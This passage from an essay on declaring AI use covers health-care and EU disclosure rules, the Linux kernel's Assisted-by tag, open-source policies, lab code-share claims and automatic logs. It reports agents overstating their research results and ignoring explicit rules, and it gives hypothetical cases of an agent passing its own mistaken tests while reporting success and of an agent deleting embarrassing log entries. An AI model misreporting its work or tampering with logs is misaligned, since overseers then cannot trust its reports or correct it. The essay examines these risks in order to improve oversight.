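Some lawmakers have tried to make declarations more useful by requiring them only when no person has checked the AI's work. California did this for health care in September 2024 with AB 3030. A clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must say that AI generated the message and give clear instructions for contacting a person (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). The clinic can leave both out if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. Legislators added that exemption while the bill was under discussion, according to the Medical Board of California (2024), which has jurisdiction over violations by physicians.

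The rule is simple to state:

disclaimer required = AI wrote the message, and no qualified person reviewed it

California's rule requires a disclaimer only on AI-drafted messages that no clinician has reviewed, so a patient who sees one has good reason to question the message. Suppose a clinic sends 400 messages in a week, AI drafts 134 of them, and clinicians review 130 of the drafts. Only the four unreviewed messages would carry a disclaimer. If the law required one on every AI draft, a third of all messages would carry it, and patients would soon stop noticing. The rule also gives the clinic a reason to review more messages, because readers tend to trust people less when they know AI helped.

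The weakness is that the clinic decides whether a review took place. Suppose two clinics each send 100 AI-drafted messages, and five drafts at each clinic contain a wrong dose. Clinicians at the first clinic read carefully and catch four errors. Clinicians at the second skim each draft for a few seconds, click "approve" and catch one. Neither clinic adds disclaimers, although one patient of the first clinic and four patients of the second get a wrong dose. Lawyers on LexBlog similarly advise providers not to let review become "a rubber stamp" and note concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

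A clinic could test its reviews by planting errors in a small sample of AI drafts and counting how many the clinicians catch. Software would need to stop those drafts from reaching patients. The clinic should also keep an internal record of every AI draft. If a model confused two drugs, the clinic couldn't find all the affected messages by looking for disclaimers, because messages reviewed by a clinician wouldn't have one.

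### Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act

The European Union applies a similar exemption to published text. Under Article 50(4) of its AI Act, organisations that publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose if AI generated or manipulated it. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has controlled its content, provided that a named person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

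This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A separate duty requires companies that provide AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, with a later deadline of 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August. The European Commission (2026) approved the content of its guidelines on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready. By November, the webpage for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered them in 23 languages. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation of the law.

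The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define review much more strictly than California does. The reviewer must know the subject, deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval by an editor doesn't count. The exemption lapses if somebody uses AI to make a substantive change after the review, so a writer who checks a text, asks a chatbot to polish it and publishes the result unread would lose it. The publisher must also make it easy to find the name and contact details of whoever has editorial responsibility.

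Even with a better definition, someone who reads an unlabelled article can't tell whether a person wrote it, an expert checked an AI's draft, or an editor glanced at the draft and wrongly decided that this was enough. Regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). But they usually need a reason to investigate, most likely an error that has already reached the public.

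In Europe, a report like Deloitte's would probably fall outside Article 50(4) while it was confidential advice to a ministry, since the Commission lists a consultant's advice to a client on complying with regulations as an example of text the article doesn't cover. Once the ministry put the report online, the consultancy could argue that it needed no label because its partners had reviewed it. Invented quotations would be strong evidence that nobody had checked the facts, but somebody like Rudge would have to find them first. The exemption would then help a regulator punish the firm, but the report's readers would not have been warned.

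### Strangers, third parties and existing liability

A tutor has often met the student and read their earlier work, so even a vague declaration can be informative. If a student who struggled all term submits a superb essay and declares "some help with structure", the tutor can ask about it. A judge, a government department or a patient may know nothing about how the author normally works, so they need specific facts, such as the numbers of the paragraphs that AI drafted and the name of the person who checked them.

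The people who are harmed may never see the declaration. The jobseekers whom Australia penalises had no part in hiring Deloitte, and the refund went to the department. A consultancy and its client might both be content with a short, vague declaration, since it saves the consultancy work and gets the client its report sooner. That is a reason to publish the declaration with the report, so that academics and welfare groups can examine it for the people affected.

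Lawyers, consultants and doctors are also liable for their mistakes whether or not they make a declaration, and that can make them less candid. A ministry needs to know if nobody has checked a consultancy's cost estimates, but the consultancy's lawyers would want to delete a sentence saying so, because the ministry could quote it in a lawsuit. The ministry could agree in the contract not to hold such a sentence in a draft against the firm, provided that somebody checks the estimates before the final version.

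## Using declarations in software projects and AI laboratories

A judge or a ministry can still treat AI-written text as unusual, but in some software teams AI writes nearly everything. Nolan (2026) reported in January, in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, hadn't written any code for more than two months. If Cherny had to declare whether he had used AI, he would answer "yes" for every change.

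It is possible to calculate how much information the answer loses. If a share p of changes get a "yes", the average information in each answer, in bits, is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Asking whether a change involved AI yields one bit of information on average when half of the changes do, 0.29 bits when 95% do and 0.08 bits when 99% do. A team that uses AI in 99% of its changes would learn more from a question whose answer still varies between changes, such as whether a person has read every line.

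Naming the AI is also harder in software projects. A programmer can give a task to an agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps, and that agent may divide the task among several others. One agent might write a function, a second might use a different model to write tests for it, and a third might rewrite both. If the function has a bug, a declaration that lists all the models won't show which one introduced it.

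The same system may also write the code, its summary and the declaration. Suppose an agent is told to block refunds above €500 but misreads the limit as €5,000. It writes code and tests that both use €5,000, so the tests pass, and it reports in the summary that the limit works as specified. The code, tests and summary agree only because they repeat the same mistake.

### Agents' reports on their own work

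Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has compared what agents wrote about their research with what they achieved. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper. They ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and Epoch measured how much of SDPO's improvement they matched:

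share of the gain = (agent's score − starting score) ÷ (SDPO's score − starting score)

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, closing 15% of the gap between ordinary training and SDPO, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 closed 2%, according to Owen's full report (2026). If ordinary training scored 40 points and SDPO 60, for example, closing 15% of the gap would mean scoring 43. The models' write-ups overstated their results, as Owen and Bye note in their subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

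Epoch could spot the exaggeration because it had its own measurements and a human result to compare them with. A manager who reads an agent's summary of a week's work usually has neither. The test covered a single research problem, and the exaggerated claims were about results rather than who did what. But the same agent could write both kinds of claim, and a claim to have checked everything is at least as easy to overstate as a test score.

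In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then graded the output. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. A declaration that AI did 100% of the engineering would have been true, but readers could not have used it to judge whether the research was any good.

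According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account of the same study, the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats to their existing findings and persisting with unpromising ideas. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring, how often to get a review from an AI tool and how long the paper could be. So a company that tells an agent to note every source it uses can't assume the notes will be complete.

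### The Linux kernel's tag

Programmers save their work in commits, each of which records exactly which lines changed, who submitted them and when. This makes a commit a better place to declare AI use than a cover sheet. From version 7.0 of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, patches (proposed changes) made with AI were supposed to carry an "Assisted-by" tag in the commit, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). An AI agent may not add the separate "Signed-off-by" tag, which a person uses to certify that they have the right to contribute the code.

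The original tag named the tool and the model version, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus". Together with the sign-off, it linked the changed lines to the model and the person responsible, which few academic declarations do. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for recording the model. A court might issue a copyright ruling that affected one model's output, or a model might turn out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. In either case, the project could find the commits made with that model. He wouldn't guess whether this would ever be useful.

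But the tag didn't show what the model had done. The kernel developer David Hildenbrand (2026) complained that he didn't know whether a contributor had used a language model if there was no tag, and still didn't know how they had used it if there was one. In another message in the same discussion, the writer asked how much help required a tag, and gave examples that ranged from generating a patch in one attempt to having a model write it and then reviewing it carefully. Both patches could carry the same tag, though a maintainer would want to treat them very differently.

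In July 2026 the project shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Christian Brauner, who wrote the change, argued that naming models gave AI companies free advertising and added little useful information. Theodore Tso pointed out that some developers use unreleased models whose names aren't public (quoted in Carvalho Chehab, 2026). The shorter tag avoided both problems, but nobody could use it to trace a particular model, which both of Corbet's reasons required. In the discussion of Corbet's *coding-assistants* patch (2026), Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding the tasks instead, such as design, code generation and tests. He had found it easy to teach an agent to fill these in. Reviewers would find the tasks more useful than the bare tag, though the project would rely on the agent's own account of them.

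Corbet counted 706 tagged commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. For Linux 7.3, the share was about 10% of 18,533 commits, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). The increase could reflect more AI use, better compliance or both. Kernel developers believed that actual AI use was much higher. Many contributors hadn't heard of the rule, others deliberately ignored it, and at least one maintainer removed the tags before accepting patches.

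Developers disagreed about the rule. In a message that Stoakes (2026) quotes, Vlastimil Babka argued that the project couldn't enforce it because people could deny using AI. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, at first wanted to get more people to follow it, as another of Stoakes's messages shows, but by October he supported removing it. Corbet had already warned that "a rule that everybody ignores is less than useful."

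In October the maintainers agreed to drop the tag. They still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the cover letter that introduces it rather than in the permanent history, according to a report by the news site LWN quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). The change was still awaiting adoption on 16 October, but the current version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer mentions the tag. The proposal did not change a separate document on generated content, cited in a July message, that asks contributors to disclose code-generation tools.

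A cover letter suits a reviewer, who needs the information once and can ask for more, but it is less convenient for someone tracing a fault three years later. The blogger behind LPAR objects that when serious defects appear, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused them. This loss is real but small, because few people used the tag.

LPAR also raises a concern about the kernel's copyright, because US guidance tells applicants to claim only the parts that people wrote. A good record of those parts would help in a dispute. But LPAR's conclusion that nobody could enforce Linux's licence without such a record seems too strong, since people wrote a vast amount of the kernel before AI assistants existed.

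The remaining rules may be more useful than the tag. An AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug must try to create a reproducer, a short program or procedure that triggers it. The assistant must then write a fix and test it, and must state explicitly if it couldn't test the fix or create a reproducer. A maintainer who can run the reproducer and watch the kernel fail doesn't have to trust the assistant's claim that the bug exists.

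### What other projects require

Some projects refuse AI help instead of asking contributors to describe it. Gentoo, another Linux-based project, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and the operating system NetBSD presumes such code to be "tainted" and requires written approval for it, as It's FOSS notes. A ban is clear, but contributors can hide AI use as easily as they can under a disclosure rule, and they have more reason to.

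More projects choose disclosure. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 AI policies from popular open-source projects and found that 137 (48.8%) require disclosure. Another 131 give no guidance, and 13 state that contributors needn't disclose AI use. Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, promises not to penalise people for using AI but rejects contributions if it suspects undisclosed use. That gives AI users a good reason to declare, but programmers who used no AI could also have their work rejected if their code looks AI-generated.

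The project PicoClaw asks for the extent of assistance. As *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes, contributors choose between three levels:

- fully AI-generated, with the contributor having reviewed and validated the code
- mostly AI-generated, with significant changes by the contributor
- mostly human-written, with suggestions from AI or no AI help at all

These levels mix up who wrote the code with who checked it. A contributor who submits AI code without reading it has no truthful level to choose, although that is the case maintainers most need to know about. Someone who used no AI has to choose the same level as someone who accepted its suggestions.

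In its policy for Terraform, a tool for managing computing infrastructure, HashiCorp directly asks any agent submitting a change to identify itself in the title "for expedited processing". The promise of speed might encourage disclosure, unless contributors suspect that their changes will be rejected quickly.

Studies of code outside the kernel also find tags incomplete. *Agent or Human?* (2026) found explicit signs of an AI agent in 5.0% of 6,618 proposed changes that a research dataset had labelled as human work. That is a minimum, because developers can switch off or delete the signatures that agents add. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) found no such signatures in 23,065 commits by students on a prototyping course, even though students named AI tools in their written project descriptions.

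Searching for the names of AI tools causes the opposite error. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found 13,617 commits that mentioned one, but only 31% explicitly credited AI with any of the work. Most of the others mentioned a tool for another reason, as in "add Copilot support".

Even a correct tag can mislead later readers, because people and agents keep changing the code. *Agent or Human?* cites a study in which human developers made most of the later changes to agent-generated files. It also cites evidence that people working on agents' proposals more often guide the agent and enforce project conventions than edit the code themselves. A programmer could spend hours telling an agent what to fix, and the commit would show only the agent's lines.

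### What share of a laboratory's code AI writes

AI laboratories often describe their reliance on AI with a single percentage. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he told an interviewer that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it was true "on many teams".

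Ryan Greenblatt examined the claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. He concluded that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines (those accepted into a team's shared code) on a minority of teams, but more like 50% across the company. The company-wide share would probably be closer to 90% if it included all code that was useful in any way, such as scripts run only once. These figures are estimates, because Anthropic hadn't published a count with a definition of what it included.

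AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the 50% figure is out of date. But it is still hard to decide what to count. For instance, Cherny's figure of 100% in January 2026 was for his own code, not the whole company's.

Suppose developers merge 1,000 new lines of code into a payroll program. AI wrote 900 of them, including 600 lines of tests and configuration. A person wrote the other 100, which control who can see whose salary. The AI also wrote 2,000 lines of temporary scripts that nobody merged.

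| What counts | AI's lines | Total lines | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines and temporary scripts | 2,900 | 3,000 | 97% |
| All merged lines | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Merged lines without tests and configuration | 300 | 400 | 75% |
| Access rights | 0 | 100 | 0% |

A security reviewer who wants to know whether staff can read each other's payslips should start with the last row. Even there, AI may have influenced the code despite the 0% figure. If one of the AI's tests wrongly requires every manager to have access to every salary, a programmer whose correct rule fails that test may change the rule to pass it. The mistake would then have come from the AI, even though the programmer typed all 100 lines.

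A high share of AI-written lines also doesn't show that the work went much faster. Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI really wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. One reader objected that the quality of merged code would have to have fallen a long way for that to be true, and would have been surprised by a gain of less than four times. Time spent on other work could also keep the gain small. If an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI removes 90% of that time, the same work takes 64% of a week (60% + 4%). That is about 1.6 times as fast, before counting time spent reviewing the AI's code.

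Greenblatt said that if Anthropic considers the figure important, it should publish the figure somewhere more credible than an interview and explain precisely how it was measured. He suggested a system card, the document a laboratory publishes about a model's abilities and risks, because laboratories have more safeguards against false statements there.

### AI's part in research and safety documents

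The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much AI is speeding up the development of more powerful AI, which is a bigger safety question. OpenAI has published a more detailed breakdown. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, it used a framework from Epoch AI to sort its coding agents' activity into six phases of research, including choosing a direction, designing an approach, and building code and datasets. Readers can at least see whether agents mostly carry out experiments or also help to choose them. OpenAI also reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. It noted that use of its coding agent and the supply of computing power had both grown, so the record doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI.

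METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the overall effect at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research and development. If AI accounts for just over half of the extra speed, it adds about a quarter of the current pace, on top of whatever it contributed before. This figure is much more useful than the share of lines, but it is uncertain, and outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted parts of the report.

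Laboratory staff can misjudge AI's part as well. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that early claims of large research gains from the model hadn't held up. Anthropic relied mainly on its experience of using the model every day to judge that the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers. That experience is valuable evidence, but readers can't examine it as they could a set of logged projects with named reviewers.

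Laboratories could also use Kirgis and colleagues' method to report AI's part in research. A laboratory could regularly give agents a question that its own researchers had just answered, have those researchers grade the results before reading the agents' summaries, and publish the grades. Two papers are far too few to measure a trend, and the grading takes experts' time. But the laboratory would be reporting what AI can do without people, rather than how many lines it wrote under their direction.

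Declarations need similar detail when AI helps to produce the safety document itself. "AI assisted in preparing this report" could mean that AI corrected the grammar or that it produced the evidence. Suppose a laboratory has one of its models grade 10,000 answers from a new model for dangerous content, and a person rechecks 200 at random and disagrees with six. That 3% error rate suggests about 300 wrong grades overall. An outside reviewer would need the name of the grading model, the number of answers rechecked and the number of disagreements. The reviewer would also want to know if the two models are closely related, because they might share a weakness that makes the grader miss the new model's mistakes.

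### What automatic logs supply

A coding tool can record what the AI did as it happens, whereas a coursework declaration depends on the student remembering it and being willing to admit it. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026 to find out what kind of work they did, who did it and whether it succeeded, which nobody could have learned from cover sheets. A company's own log could also record the model version, the files an agent changed, the commands it ran and which tests failed before the last one passed. If an agent reports that all tests passed, a colleague can check the log to see whether it ran them.

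People in software firms often can't supply these facts. Verì (2026), in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, describes interviews at one firm in which 59 of 65 people were unaware of any AI policy or unclear about its details, including 31 of the 36 who used AI most often. On one team's form, ten people answered a question about whether AI acted without supervision or needed approval, and four were unsure. In another team, 32 of 33 people said their agent could take actions such as editing files or running commands, but their answers didn't show whether it had done so or how closely anyone had supervised it.

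A log could answer the first of those questions but only part of the second. It can show that a named person clicked "approve", but not whether they understood what they approved. *Agent or Human?* describes a contribution that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. Someone who approved it three minutes after opening it would have had to read nearly 50 lines a second, so the log would be good evidence that they hadn't reviewed it properly. If they had kept it open for two days, the log wouldn't show whether they had spent that time reading it.

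Logs also don't show who made the important judgements. A programmer may discuss a design with a colleague over lunch and then type one sentence to an agent, which writes 3,000 lines. In the log, nearly all the work would appear to be the agent's, although the two people decided what to build. Or the agent may suggest three designs, and the programmer may pick the first without thinking. In both cases, the programmer's last instruction in the log could be "Go ahead". A company that wants to know who made the decisions has to ask the programmer to record the reason for each choice when making it.

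An agent with permission to edit its own log could also remove an embarrassing command, so the company should store the log where its agents can't change it. Complete logs may contain passwords or customers' data, and they are long. A reviewer is unlikely to read 10,000 entries and may ask another AI to summarise them, but then the reviewer is again relying on an AI's account. The summary should link each claim to the entry that supports it, so a person can check a few of the claims.

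For the payroll program, the company could ask a named person to log in as an ordinary employee and try to open someone else's payslip. A log of the attempt and the refusal would be evidence that the access rule works for that employee.
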